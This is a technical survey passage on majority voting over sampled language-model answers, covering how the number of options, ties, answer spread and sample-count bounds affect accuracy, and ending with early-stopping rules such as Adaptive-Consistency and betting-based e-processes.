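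Adding plausible options makes a question harder, so single-sample accuracy usually falls. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions, tested two models on questions with between 2 and 10 options. Averaged over five training set-ups, accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B was 78.7% with two options, 69.4% with four and 56.7% with ten. For Qwen2-7B, it fell from 71.5% with two options to 48.7% with ten. As options are added, the share of samples the correct answer needs to win the vote may fall, but so does the probability that a sample is correct. Whether voting gets easier depends on which falls faster on each question.

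### One record of right and wrong answers, many possible scores

The same uncertainty affects anyone who scores votes from stored right/wrong marks. In an example from Gui and colleagues, a question has 20 valid answers, eight of them correct, and the vote uses nine of the 20, drawn at random. The correct answer wins 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong answers are all the same, and 97.8% of the time if they are all different.

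Both figures follow from R, the number of correct answers among the nine drawn. When the wrong answers all agree, the correct answer needs at least five votes, and the probability that R ≥ 5 is 20.5%. When the wrong answers all differ, two correct votes win, and a single correct vote ties with eight others. Accuracy is then P(R ≥ 2) + P(R = 1)/9 = 97.8%.

Gui and colleagues prove that every other arrangement of the wrong answers gives a result within this range. Suppose the correct answer has r votes and two wrong answers, with x and y votes, merge into one.

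- If x + y is more than r, the merged answer beats the correct one.
- If x + y equals r, the merged answer ties with the correct one. This is a new tie unless one of the two had no votes to begin with.
- If x + y is less than r, the result does not change.

Merging wrong answers therefore never helps the correct answer, and splitting them never hurts it. The correct answer does worst when repeated merging has put all the errors on one answer, and best when repeated splitting has made every wrong answer different.

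A multiple-choice question does not have enough options for 12 different wrong answers. The best possible case is then an even spread, with the counts for the wrong options differing by at most one. Gui and colleagues prove this by moving one wrong answer at a time from a more common option to a less common one. As long as the two counts differ by at least two, the move cannot lower the average score, because it weakens the stronger of the two rivals. Applying their result to the 20 answers gives these ranges:

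| Possible answers | Largest even spread of the 12 errors | Accuracy with nine votes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 20.5 |
| 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 20.5 to 70.3 |
| 10 | 2, 2, 2 and six 1s | 20.5 to 92.2 |
| No limit | twelve 1s | 20.5 to 97.8 |

The worst-case score doesn't depend on the number of possible answers, because all the errors can fall on one wrong answer however many there are. With two possible answers, every wrong vote must go to the same one, so the best and worst cases are the same. If the number of valid votes is also odd, ties are impossible and the right/wrong marks determine the score exactly. With an even number, the score also depends on how ties are scored.

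Abstentions complicate this because an output marked wrong may be an abstention rather than a vote for a wrong answer. On Snarks, a two-option test, right/wrong marks alone narrowed Vicuna-13B's accuracy with nine votes only to a 70.43-point range. Recording the number of abstentions cut the range to 8.35 points, and also accounting for the two-answer limit cut it to zero. On SuperGPQA, where most questions have ten options, knowing the number of abstentions and the number of options still left ranges of accuracy 7.8 to 14.0 points wide, depending on the model.

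Concentrated errors give the lowest accuracy at any fixed number of votes, but they do not always give the largest loss from adding votes. Gui and colleagues show this with seven stored answers, two of them correct, and an increase from three votes to seven:

| How the five wrong answers split | Three votes (%) | Seven votes (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 0, 0 | 14.3 | 0 | −14.3 |
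| 3, 1, 1 | 27.6 | 0 | −27.6 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 29.5 | 33.3 | +3.8 |

With a 3–1–1 split, the leading wrong answer often fails to win a small vote but always wins the full vote. The partial spread raises the score for small votes without changing the eventual winner. An evaluator who knows only that a question has four options can't tell from right/wrong marks whether more votes will help.

### Guessing floors and the lowest possible agreement

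Random guessing among K possible answers scores 1/K on average, which is 50% on yes/no questions, 25% with four options and 10% with ten. Voting does not change this when all K answers are equally probable, because each is equally likely to win. Liu notes that accuracy stays at 1/K as the number of samples grows to infinity. UL2's results on Coinflip fit this pattern.

The different floors make raw scores hard to compare across tests. A common correction rescales accuracy so that guessing scores zero and a perfect result scores one:

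(accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K).

A raw score of 60% becomes 0.20 on a yes/no test, 0.47 with four options and 0.56 with ten.

A model can also score 1/K while favouring one option. Suppose it knows nothing about the questions but picks A 40% of the time and B, C and D 20% each. If each letter is correct equally often, it scores 25% on single answers. With unlimited votes it always returns A and still scores 25%, but its accuracy on individual questions changes, rising from 40% to 100% when A is correct and falling from 20% to 0% when it isn't. Such preferences are common enough that *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a statistical analysis of 189 language models, estimates a separate set of position preferences for each model.

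Small answer sets also put a floor under agreement. When n valid votes fall on K answers, the winner must have at least n/K of them, rounded up. With nine votes, the lowest possible agreement is 5/9 on a yes/no question, 3/9 with four options and 1/9 with nine or more. Chance alone produces agreement well above these minimums:

| Nine random guesses | Two options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible agreement | 56% | 33% |
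| Average agreement | 64% | 43% |
| Chance that at least six of nine agree | 51% | 4% |

Agreement of six out of nine is no evidence of knowledge on a yes/no question, since coin tosses reach it about half the time. On a four-option question, it is evidence that the model is not guessing evenly, though the model may be favouring a wrong answer. A fixed agreement threshold therefore means different things on the two kinds of test. When Zhang and colleagues study votes won by a wrong answer, they allow for this by dividing agreement by the share each wrong option would get if errors were spread evenly. At 40% single-sample accuracy, that share is 0.6 with two options and 0.2 with four.

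### Ties and even numbers of votes

In the first table, the fourth vote did nothing for the yes/no question but raised accuracy by 3.8 points with four options. With two possible answers and fair tie-breaking, an even number of votes always has the same accuracy as the odd number just below it. Liu proves this by deleting a vote:

1. Draw 2m independent answers, then delete one at random. The remaining 2m − 1 are still independent draws from the same answer distribution, so a vote among them has the accuracy of an ordinary vote of 2m − 1.
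2. If one answer led before the deletion, it had at least m + 1 votes. It keeps at least m of the remaining 2m − 1, which is still a majority, so the winner does not change.
3. If the vote was tied at m each, the deleted vote is equally likely to be for either answer. Each answer therefore wins after the deletion with probability 1/2, just as it would under a fair tie-break.

The result is the same in every case, so for a yes/no question, voting over four samples is exactly as accurate as voting over three but uses a third more compute.

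*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) proves the same result by adding a vote instead. The extra vote matters only if the previous 2m − 1 votes were split m to m − 1. It can then turn a win or a loss into a tie, and the two effects cancel exactly.

This works only if the tie-break is fair. Returning the answer sampled first is also fair, because in a tie either answer is equally likely to have come first. Scoring ties as wrong is unfair, as the drop from one sample to two in Scorio's example showed. A rule that always favours "no" would raise accuracy on questions where "no" is correct and lower it on the others.

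With more than two possible answers, step 2 of the proof fails, because an answer can lead without a majority and lose its lead when one vote is deleted. Suppose the four votes are A, A, B and C, and A is correct. A wins with a score of 1. Deleting B or C leaves A in the lead, but deleting either A leaves a three-way tie, which A wins only a third of the time. The average score after a deletion is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3, so the fourth vote raises the score from an average of 2/3 to 1.

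The fourth vote can also make the correct answer less likely to win. If the votes are B, B, A and C, the correct answer A loses, but if one vote were deleted at random, A would win one time in six. The overall effect depends on the answer distribution. With probabilities of 0.4 for the correct answer and 0.2 for each of three others, accuracy rises from 44.8% with three votes to 48.6% with four. With probabilities of 0.3 for the correct answer and 0.5 and 0.2 for two wrong ones, accuracy falls from 27.6% to 27.0%.

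Voting over two samples is an exception, since it has the same accuracy as taking one sample for any K. If the two answers differ, they tie, and breaking the tie at random is the same as picking one of the two samples at random.

### Nominal and effective options

A vote depends on how many options actually receive answers. The number of options printed on the test, its nominal K, only limits how far errors can spread. The three-vote formula gives a natural measure of that spread, the effective number of wrong answers, which is 1/M if two wrong answers match with probability M. It equals K − 1 when errors spread evenly over the wrong options and 1 when they all fall on one option.

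Suppose a four-option question has probabilities of 0.40 for the correct answer and 0.50, 0.05 and 0.05 for the wrong ones. Two sampled wrong answers match 71% of the time, so the question has 1.4 effective wrong answers instead of three. Voting over three samples is correct 39.4% of the time, compared with 44.8% if the wrong answers were equally likely. As the number of samples grows, accuracy approaches zero because one wrong answer is more likely than the correct one. The effective number summarizes how the wrong answers are spread, but whether the correct answer wins in the long run depends only on whether it is more likely than the most common wrong answer.

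Test designers have long known that many wrong options attract few examinees. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, cite a guideline that each wrong option should attract about 5% of examinees, except on very easy questions. They also measured how three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters spread probability across the options, using 1,000 four-option questions from each of four benchmarks. For each question, they removed the model's preferred option and calculated how evenly the remaining probability was spread over the other three, from 0 (all on one option) to 1 (perfectly even). The averages ranged from 0.49 on CommonsenseQA to 0.57 on ARC. A value of 0.54, within this range, is equivalent to about 1.8 equally likely options.

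These figures come from the probabilities the model gave the answer letters without any reasoning, and the remaining options include the correct one whenever the model preferred a wrong one. They suggest that the options compete unevenly, but they don't give the effective number of wrong answers in a vote over reasoning traces. Fei and colleagues also turned reasoning off, so their analysis has the same limitation. Across 31,554 questions, they found that models' preferences among wrong options were systematic enough to estimate the models' ability from wrong answers alone. Those estimates had a rank correlation of 0.94 with estimates from all the answers, which would be impossible if errors fell evenly on every wrong option.

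Other researchers have changed the number of options directly. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning about fables, compares eight-option questions with five-option versions made by removing wrong options the model had never chosen. With five options, accuracy rose only from 71.7% to 73.1% for GPT-4o and from 63.1% to 63.9% for Llama 3.3 70B. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026), Gemini-3-Pro-preview scored 99.98% with four options and 98.98% with a hundred. With so few errors, a vote on the hundred-option questions would have had almost no wrong answers to split among the 99 wrong options.

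The nominal number can also mislead in the other direction, because a question with no listed options may still have few likely answers. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025) tested this on 128 problems from MATH. They listed the most common answers in the benchmark's training set and guessed those answers for every problem without reading it. The first 1,000 answers included the correct one for 73% of the problems, compared with 97% for 1,000 samples from Llama-3-70B. Every model they tested from the small Pythia family did worse than the list. On EntityQuestions, a set of factual questions, some types of question have so few possible answers that with enough guesses the list beat the stronger models too.

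Those percentages are pass@k scores, so they do not show how often two wrong answers to the same problem match. They do show that "any number" poorly describes the answers in such tests. Gui and colleagues' stored outputs give a more direct indication. Across 64 outputs per question on MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gave a median of 22 distinct answers before further training and at most 5.5 afterward. After that training, an open-ended problem typically had about as many competing answers as a multiple-choice question.

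## How many samples one question needs

The number of samples a vote needs to return the mode depends mainly on the margin, and much less on K, the number of possible answers. Suppose a user knows the margin, fixes the sample count in advance and accepts a 5% chance that the vote returns another answer.

### A guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality

*Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) gives a formula for this case in terms of the margin δ and the accepted chance ε of missing the mode. The derivation considers each rival answer separately.

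1. Score each vote +1 if it goes to the mode, −1 if it goes to the rival and 0 if it goes anywhere else. The total score is the mode's lead over that rival.
2. The expected score of one vote is the mode's probability minus the rival's, which is at least δ.
3. The rival catches up only if the total is zero or less, so the average score must fall at least δ below its expected value. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded values can stray. Here it caps the probability at exp(−nδ²/2).
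4. The vote misses the mode only if at least one of the K − 1 rivals catches up. Adding up their probabilities gives at most (K − 1) × exp(−nδ²/2).

Setting this total to ε or less and solving for n gives

n ≥ (2/δ²) × ln((K − 1)/ε).

With a margin of 0.2 and ε = 5%, the formula gives these counts:

| Possible answers (K) | Samples that suffice |
|---|---|
| 2 | 150 |
| 4 | 205 |
| 10 | 260 |
| 1,000 | 496 |

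Going from one rival answer to 999 multiplies the number of samples needed by only 3.3. Each rival adds one term to the sum in step 4, but every extra vote shrinks all the terms by the same factor, so the number of samples needed grows only logarithmically with K. The margin has a much larger effect. With two answers, halving it from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the number needed from 150 to 600, and halving it again raises the number to 2,397. Each halving requires about four times as many samples because the mode's expected lead grows in proportion to n, while the random variation in that lead grows only with the square root of n.

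The proof assumes only that the votes are drawn independently from one answer distribution. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves the same bound for votes among randomly drawn members of an ensemble, then applies it to ordinary self-consistency.

Even with only a logarithmic dependence on K, the formula can overstate the effect of K because it treats every rival as being as likely as the runner-up. Suppose the mode has a probability of 0.5, the runner-up has 0.3, and 998 other answers share the remaining 0.2 equally. The formula gives 496 samples. Using each rival's own gap in step 3 reduces this to 150, the same as for two answers, because the 998 rare answers together add less than 1 in 100,000 to the bound on the probability of a wrong vote.

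### Why the bound misleads about small answer sets

At a given margin, a yes/no question usually needs the most samples, although Hoeffding's formula suggests it needs the fewest. The formula uses only the gap between two answers, but the number of votes they receive also matters.

A yes/no question with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has the same margin, 0.2, as a four-option question with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Every vote on the yes/no question moves the lead up or down by one, but 40% of the votes on the four-option question go to the other two options and leave the lead over a given rival unchanged. The expected lead is therefore the same, but it varies less with four options.

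The Chernoff bound takes this into account. It starts from the fact that the lead is zero or less exactly when exp(−s × lead) is at least 1, for any positive number s. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most the average value of exp(−s × lead). If the mode has probability p₁ and the rival has p₂, the average is

(p₁e⁻ˢ + p₂eˢ + 1 − p₁ − p₂)ⁿ.

Choosing s to make this as small as possible gives (1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)²)ⁿ. With K − 1 rivals, none stronger than the runner-up, the sample count becomes

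n ≥ ln((K − 1)/ε) / −ln(1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)²).

This gives 147 samples for the yes/no question and 118 for the four-option question. Bernstein's inequality, which Cordero-Encinar and Duncan also apply, uses the variance of each vote's score and gives 156 and 132 samples, respectively.

Li and Long note in a footnote that the Chernoff exponent is at least δ²/(2(p₁ + p₂)). This gives a simpler rule, that it is enough to multiply the Hoeffding count by p₁ + p₂, the share of votes that go to the top two answers. For the four-option question, this gives 0.6 × 205, or 123 samples. On a yes/no question the share is always 1, so the rule gives the full Hoeffding count.

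### Exact counts

Both bounds overstate the number of samples. If the answer distribution is known, the exact chance of missing the mode is a sum over vote counts:

Σ n!/(x₁! … x_K!) × p₁^x₁ … p_K^x_K,

where x₁ to x_K are the numbers of votes for each answer and the sum covers every outcome in which the mode does not lead. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan compute it by adding one rival at a time and keeping track of the mode's votes, the strongest rival's votes and the total so far. The work grows with K × n³, and they recommend the method for up to about 50 votes. They count ties as failures. The figures below break ties at random, as most of the earlier examples did.

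When all the rivals are equally probable, a shorter calculation works. It multiplies the probability of each possible vote count for the mode by the chance that no rival matches or beats that count, with partial credit for ties, and sums the results. The table compares the three methods for equally probable rivals and ε = 5%.

| Margin | K | Hoeffding | Chernoff | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 38 | 35 | 17 |
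| 0.4 | 4 | 52 | 31 | 16 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 65 | 25 | 14 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 150 | 147 | 67 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 205 | 118 | 61 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 260 | 83 | 46 |

At a margin of 0.2, Hoeffding's formula gives 2.2 times the exact number of samples needed when there are two possible answers, and 5.7 times when there are ten. The formula's count rises with the number of possible answers, K, even though the exact count falls.

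The Chernoff bound is closer, and Cordero-Encinar and Duncan prove that its exponent is the exact rate at which the true error shrinks as n grows. The bound leaves out a factor that falls roughly as 1/√n, which matters most when ε is fairly large. For the 0.6/0.4 question at ε = 5%, the bound gives 147 samples, while the exact number is 67. For a one-in-a-million chance of missing the mode, it gives 677, while the exact number is about 550.

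The margin usually depends on the number of options, K, although these comparisons hold it fixed. Suppose a model answers correctly 60% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. On a yes/no question, the margin is 0.2 and the vote needs 67 samples. With four options, each wrong answer has probability 0.133, so the margin is 0.467 and 12 samples are enough. With ten options, 8 are enough.

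So a yes/no question can need more than five times as many samples as a four-option question that the model answers equally well. But if all the errors on the four-option question fall on one wrong option, both questions need 67 samples.

### Questions that need three or five votes

Many questions need far fewer samples. If a yes/no question has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, three votes return the mode with probability

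0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972.

When the mode has probability 0.8 and its only rival has 0.2, a vote over five samples returns the mode 94.2% of the time and a vote over seven returns it 96.7%, so it takes seven samples to pass 95%. The next table gives the lowest probability of the mode at which a vote over a few samples reaches 95%, again with rivals of equal probability.

| Votes | Two answers | Four answers | Ten answers |
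|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 3 | 86.5% | 84.7% | 84.0% |
| 5 | 81.1% | 75.9% | 69.9% |

With three votes, the number of options hardly matters, because the mode usually wins with two votes, which is a majority. With five votes, the mode can also win without a majority, by getting two votes when the other three all differ, which is impossible on a yes/no question but common with ten options.

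When the mode has more than half of the probability, there is also a simple bound that does not depend on K. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) shows that ln(1/ε)/(2(p₁ − ½)²) samples are enough, because the mode can lose only if it gets half of the votes or fewer. In the paper's example, p₁ = 0.7 and ε = 1%, and the formula gives 58 samples. The exact count for a yes/no question with these values is 31.

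### Why no analysis can avoid the inverse square

A sharper proof could lower these bounds, but it could not remove the 1/δ² dependence for voting. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, using two answers with probabilities (1 + δ)/2 and (1 − δ)/2. After 1/δ² votes, the mode's expected lead is 1/δ votes, and for small margins the standard deviation of the lead is also about 1/δ. The expected lead is then only about one standard deviation above zero, so by the normal approximation the rival is ahead about 16% of the time. Their proof guarantees a failure rate of at least 1% for very small margins. At a margin of 0.2, 1/δ² is 25, and 25 votes return the mode 84.6% of the time.

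Huang and colleagues contrast this with best-of-n selection, in which a checker scores the n answers and the system returns the highest-scoring one. If the checker always gives the correct answer the top score, one correct sample is enough. The chance of getting at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the probability of a correct answer. Since p is at least δ whenever the correct answer is the mode, a number of samples proportional to 1/δ suffices. For the 0.6/0.4 question, where the correct answer has probability 0.6, best-of-n needs 4 samples to reach 95%, while voting needs 67. For the 0.4/0.2/0.2/0.2 question, best-of-n needs 6 and voting needs 61.

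The comparison depends on having such a checker. Huang and colleagues say they can assume one without loss of generality, because when the correct answer is the most probable one, the answer probabilities would serve as scores. But a user cannot see those probabilities directly and collects votes to estimate them. Real checkers also make mistakes. In Mouzouni's experiments, a language model asked once to judge each answer approved between 38% and 94% of the incorrect ones. The comparison is even less useful when there are few possible answers, such as "yes" and "no", because a user with a perfect checker could submit each one to it without generating any samples.

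Their upper bound for voting is also worth checking, because it doesn't depend on K, the number of possible answers. Under this bound, (2/δ²) × ln(1/ε) samples are always enough. The proof relies on the claim that the total gap between observed and true shares, summed over all answers, exceeds √(2 ln(1/ε)/n) with probability at most ε.

That claim cannot be right when there are many possible answers. With 1,000 equally likely answers and 100 samples, at least 900 answers get no votes, so the total gap is always at least 1.8, but the claim puts it below 0.245 with 95% probability. With two answers, Hoeffding's inequality proves the theorem without the claim. With more than two, the published proof does not establish the theorem. The theorem may still be true, and the exact counts of 61 and 46 are well under the 150 samples it gives at a margin of 0.2.

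Mouzouni has a sound proof of a bound without K. It works as follows:

1. List the answers in a fixed order with the mode first, and keep a running total of their shares.
2. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, every observed running total lies within η of its true value at the same time, with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−2nη²). This holds for any number of answers.
3. The mode's share is the first running total, so it is off by at most η. Any other answer's share is the difference between two running totals, so it is off by at most 2η.
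4. If η is a quarter of the margin, these errors add up to at most three quarters of the margin, and the mode still leads.

The chance of missing the mode is therefore at most 2exp(−nδ²/8), and (8/δ²) × ln(2/ε) samples are enough. At a margin of 0.2 and ε = 5%, that is 738 samples. Hoeffding's formula gives a smaller number unless there are more than about 128,000 possible answers, so the bound without K has no practical use for yes/no and multiple-choice questions.

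### When the assumptions fail

All these calculations assume independent samples. Separate calls to an unchanged model, with the same prompt and a temperature above zero, satisfy this. Mouzouni lists three ways it can fail: the provider updates the model partway through, a language model with random outputs decides which answers match, or the servers' way of batching requests links their outputs. If any two votes have correlation ρ, Mouzouni estimates that n votes carry about as much information as

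n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.05, 67 votes are worth about 16. Mouzouni describes the effect as slower improvement, but the formula also implies a ceiling. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so with this correlation no number of votes is worth more than 20 independent ones.

The calculations also assume that one answer is more probable than any other. If two answers tie for the highest probability, the margin is zero and the vote picks between them at random, no matter how many samples are drawn.

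A margin slightly above zero has almost the same effect in practice. At 0.51 and 0.49, it takes about 6,760 samples to return the mode 95% of the time. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan tested their bounds on an example with probabilities of 0.38, 0.35 and 0.27, using a million simulations. The Hoeffding, Bernstein and Chernoff bounds were all noticeably loose, while a normal approximation with corrections came very close to the exact error. For this example, Hoeffding's formula gives 8,198 samples and the plain normal approximation about 2,200. The normal approximation is easy to compute when one rival is much stronger than the others:

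n ≈ 2.71 × (p₁ + p₂ − δ²)/δ².

The number 2.71 is 1.645 squared, and corresponds to ε = 5%.

Users rarely know the margin before they sample, so stopping rules use the votes collected so far to decide when to stop sampling.

### Sample counts by margin and number of answers

The last table gives the number of samples needed to return the mode with at least 95% probability. With two answers, the margin determines both probabilities, so one exact count is enough. With four or ten answers, the count also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. The "even" columns assume all rivals are equally probable.

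The "any spread" columns hold for every distribution with that margin or a larger one. They come from the Chernoff bound, which is weakest when the top two answers take all the probability. In that case, the sample count is 2 ln((K − 1)/ε) / −ln(1 − δ²).

| Margin | Two answers | Four answers, even | Four answers, any spread | Ten answers, even | Ten answers, any spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
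| 0.8 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 11 |
| 0.6 | 7 | 7 | 19 | 7 | 24 |
| 0.4 | 17 | 16 | 47 | 14 | 60 |
| 0.2 | 67 | 61 | 201 | 46 | 255 |
| 0.1 | 269 | about 230 | 815 | about 150 | 1,034 |
| 0.05 | 1,081 | about 890 | 3,272 | about 550 | 4,150 |

The entries marked "about" come from a normal approximation. The "any spread" counts are sufficient but higher than necessary. If every wrong answer to a multiple-choice question is the same option, the two-answer column gives the exact count. A stricter target raises every count. For example, at a margin of 0.2 with two answers, returning the mode 99% of the time takes 133 samples instead of 67.

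These counts guarantee only that the vote returns the model's most probable answer. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan call the vote "correct", but in their formula this means that it matches that answer. If a model answers a yes/no question correctly 40% of the time, a vote over 67 samples will return the wrong answer with 95% probability. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) points out that more samples make the wrong answer even more likely to win.

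## Stopping as soon as the votes settle the matter

A user who does not know the margin can count the votes as they arrive and stop once one answer is far enough ahead. Easy questions then take few samples, which leaves more samples for hard ones. Stopping rules differ in how large a lead they require and in what the user may conclude when sampling stops.

### When the leader can no longer lose

Suppose the budget is nine samples. Once one answer has five votes, no other answer can get more than four, so the remaining samples cannot change the winner. More generally, sampling can stop when the lead over the runner-up is larger than the number of samples left. With four options, this can happen before any answer has five votes. For example, if the votes are split 4–1–1–1 after seven samples, the lead is three and only two samples remain.

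This rule always returns the same answer as the full vote, but it saves few samples. On a yes/no question with a budget of nine samples, it takes an average of 5.6 if the answer probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and 7.4 if they are 0.6 and 0.4. With a budget of 40, it can't stop before the 21st sample, even if every sample agrees. Larger savings require accepting some risk that the full vote would have returned a different answer.

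### Adaptive-Consistency

*Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan et al., 2023) introduced Adaptive-Consistency, a rule of this riskier kind. After each sample, it computes the probability that the leading answer is the mode, and it stops sampling when that probability passes 95%.

The main version, the Beta rule, compares the leader, with v₁ votes, only with the runner-up, with v₂. Let θ be the leader's true share of the probability that the two answers have between them. Before any votes, the rule treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. The votes then give each value a weight proportional to θ^v₁ × (1 − θ)^v₂, and the probability that the leader is ahead is the share of the total weight above θ = 1/2. After n unanimous votes, this is

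1 − (1/2)^(n+1).

That gives 93.75% after three unanimous votes and 96.9% after four, so with a 95% threshold, sampling stops after four votes if they all agree. If one early vote disagrees, sampling stops at 6–1, and if two disagree, it stops at 8–2.

The Dirichlet version compares the leader with every other answer at once. If the number of possible answers is known and the prior over their shares is uniform, a unanimous vote passes 95% after four samples when there are two possible answers, five when there are four, and seven when there are ten. More possible answers require more samples because any of them might really be the most common. The Beta rule doesn't account for the number of possible answers, so it stops at four in every case. In the paper, the Dirichlet version considers only the answers seen so far, and a third version allows for new ones. Aggarwal and colleagues found that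 all three performed about equally well. They used the Beta rule for their main results because it took 0.03 milliseconds per check, compared with roughly 100 for the others.

"Let's Sample Step by Step" tests its stopping rule, Adaptive-Consistency, on 17 datasets with three models, mostly with a cap of 40 samples. On average, the rule used 3.3 times fewer samples than a fixed vote, and accuracy fell by less than 0.1 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed an average of 10.0 samples where the fixed vote used 40, and the weaker Vicuna-13B needed 21.7. The largest reduction was 7.9 times, on the true/false test Boolean Expressions, where the rule stopped after about five samples. With an average of ten samples per question, the rule was about 3 points more accurate on GSM8K than a fixed vote of ten.

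A user who pays for each answer has to trust the provider to apply the stopping rule honestly. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) shows that a dishonest provider can generate more answers than necessary and still make each one look as if the rule required it.

### Stopping on a unanimous window

Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Escape Sky-High Cost*, proposed a rule that needs no probability calculation. Early-stopping self-consistency draws samples in small batches, called windows, and stops when every answer in a window agrees. If no window is unanimous, it takes an ordinary vote over all the samples in the budget. The experiments used windows of five samples and a budget of 40, except on MATH, where they used windows of eight and a budget of 64. The table gives the average number of samples drawn.

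| Test | Possible answers | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (budget of 64) | open-ended | 42.4 | 52.4 | 62.5 |
| GSM8K | any number | 8.0 | 14.7 | 31.2 |
| Last Letters (joining letters) | open-ended | 6.3 | 8.8 | 34.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 9.3 | 11.7 | 11.8 |
| StrategyQA | 2 | 7.2 | 8.5 | 11.0 |
| Coin Flip | 2 | not run | 13.0 | 14.9 |

The paper's abstract gives savings from 33.8% on MATH to 84.2% on Coin Flip. In the results table, however, 84.2% is the saving on Last Letters, and the saving on Coin Flip is 67.4%. The abstract also swaps the figures for StrategyQA and CommonsenseQA.

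Llama-2 needed 31.2 samples on GSM8K but only 14.9 on Coin Flip, although its voting accuracy on Coin Flip was just 59%. With only two possible answers, samples often agree by chance, which stops the sampling early. If a model chooses "yes" or "no" at random with equal probability, one in 16 windows of five samples is unanimous, and the chance of at least one unanimous window among eight is 40%. With four equally probable options, that chance is 3%.

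Li and colleagues argue that the risk is small, and for a window of eight they put the chance that a unanimous answer is not the most probable one at 0.2% or less. They used a normal approximation, but the exact limit is (1/2)⁸, or 0.4%. For a window of five it is 3.1%. These limits apply to only one window. If two answers are almost equally probable and the rule checks up to eight windows of five, it stops on the less probable answer about 20% of the time.

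Stopping early barely changed measured accuracy. The three largest drops from the full vote were between 0.14 and 0.19 points, all on yes/no tests. However, more individual answers can change than the benchmark average shows, because some early stops replace a wrong answer with a right one.

### Why repeated checking spoils a confidence level

Adaptive-Consistency has the same problem, since it checks after every vote. Suppose "yes" and "no" each have a probability of 0.5, so neither is the mode and any claim to have found it is false. The first four votes are unanimous 12.5% of the time, and the Beta rule then stops with a stated confidence of 96.9%. If they are not unanimous, the rule can still stop at 6–1, at 8–2, and so on. By the tenth vote it has stopped in 22% of runs, and by the 39th in 42%.

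A test with a 5% error rate when applied once at a fixed sample count has a higher error rate when it is repeated as votes come in until it passes. The margin between answers fluctuates by chance, and repeated testing can stop the sampling when a fluctuation happens to be large.

The Bayesian probability is still correct as an average over a user's questions if their values of θ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At least 95% of early stops would then return the more probable answer, however often the rule checked. But that average includes many questions with large margins, and the error rate on a particular hard question can be higher than 5%. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and a cap of 40 samples, the Beta rule stops early in 62% of runs, and 8.6% of those stops return the less probable answer.

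### A test built from bets

An anytime-valid test keeps its error rate no matter how often the user checks the result or when they stop. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) explains the idea through an imaginary gambler who bets against the null hypothesis, which here is that the leading answer is no more probable than the runner-up.

1. The first vote names the leader. The gambler then starts with one unit of money and bets on each later vote before seeing it.
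2. The gambler picks a value of θ above 1/2. A vote for the leader multiplies the money by 2θ, and a vote for the runner-up multiplies it by 2(1 − θ).
3. If the two answers are equally probable, the average multiplier is θ + (1 − θ) = 1. If the leader is less probable, the average is below 1. Either way, the gambler cannot expect to make a profit.
4. Suppose the gambler quits on reaching 20 units. The expected final amount is still at most 1, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20. This is Ville's inequality, and it covers every moment at which the gambler might check.

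A user who stops when the money reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of making a false claim about that pair of answers. The running total of money measures the evidence, and statisticians call it an e-process.

The gambler does not know the best value of θ, but can divide the starting unit evenly among all the values between 1/2 and 1. After n votes that all agree with the leader, the evidence is the average of (2θ)ⁿ over that range:

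2 × ∫ (2θ)ⁿ dθ, from 1/2 to 1, which equals (2^(n+1) − 1)/(n + 1).

| Agreeing votes (n) | Probability under the Beta rule | Evidence from betting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93.75% | 3.75 |
| 4 | 96.9% | 6.2 |
| 5 | 98.4% | 10.5 |
| 6 | 99.2% | 18.1 |
| 7 | 99.6% | 31.9 |

The evidence first passes 20 at n = 7. The betting test doesn't count the vote that identifies the leader, so it takes eight samples to settle a unanimous yes/no question. The Beta rule does count that vote and takes four.

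The two columns are closely related. After n agreeing votes, the odds in favour of the leader under the Beta rule are 2^(n+1) − 1 to one, and the evidence is those odds divided by n + 1. The evidence is smaller because the test has to hold in the worst case, where θ is exactly 1/2 and agreement by chance is most likely. The Beta rule instead averages over all values of θ below 1/2, including values near zero that would make agreement almost impossible.

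No 5% test can stop at four unanimous votes, because two equally probable answers produce them 12.5% of the time. A gambler who stakes everything on the leader each time has 32 times the starting money once five more votes agree with the first, which takes six samples in total, but loses it all on a single disagreement. Spreading the stake takes two more samples and lets the test recover from disagreement.

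### The Martingale Majority Certificate

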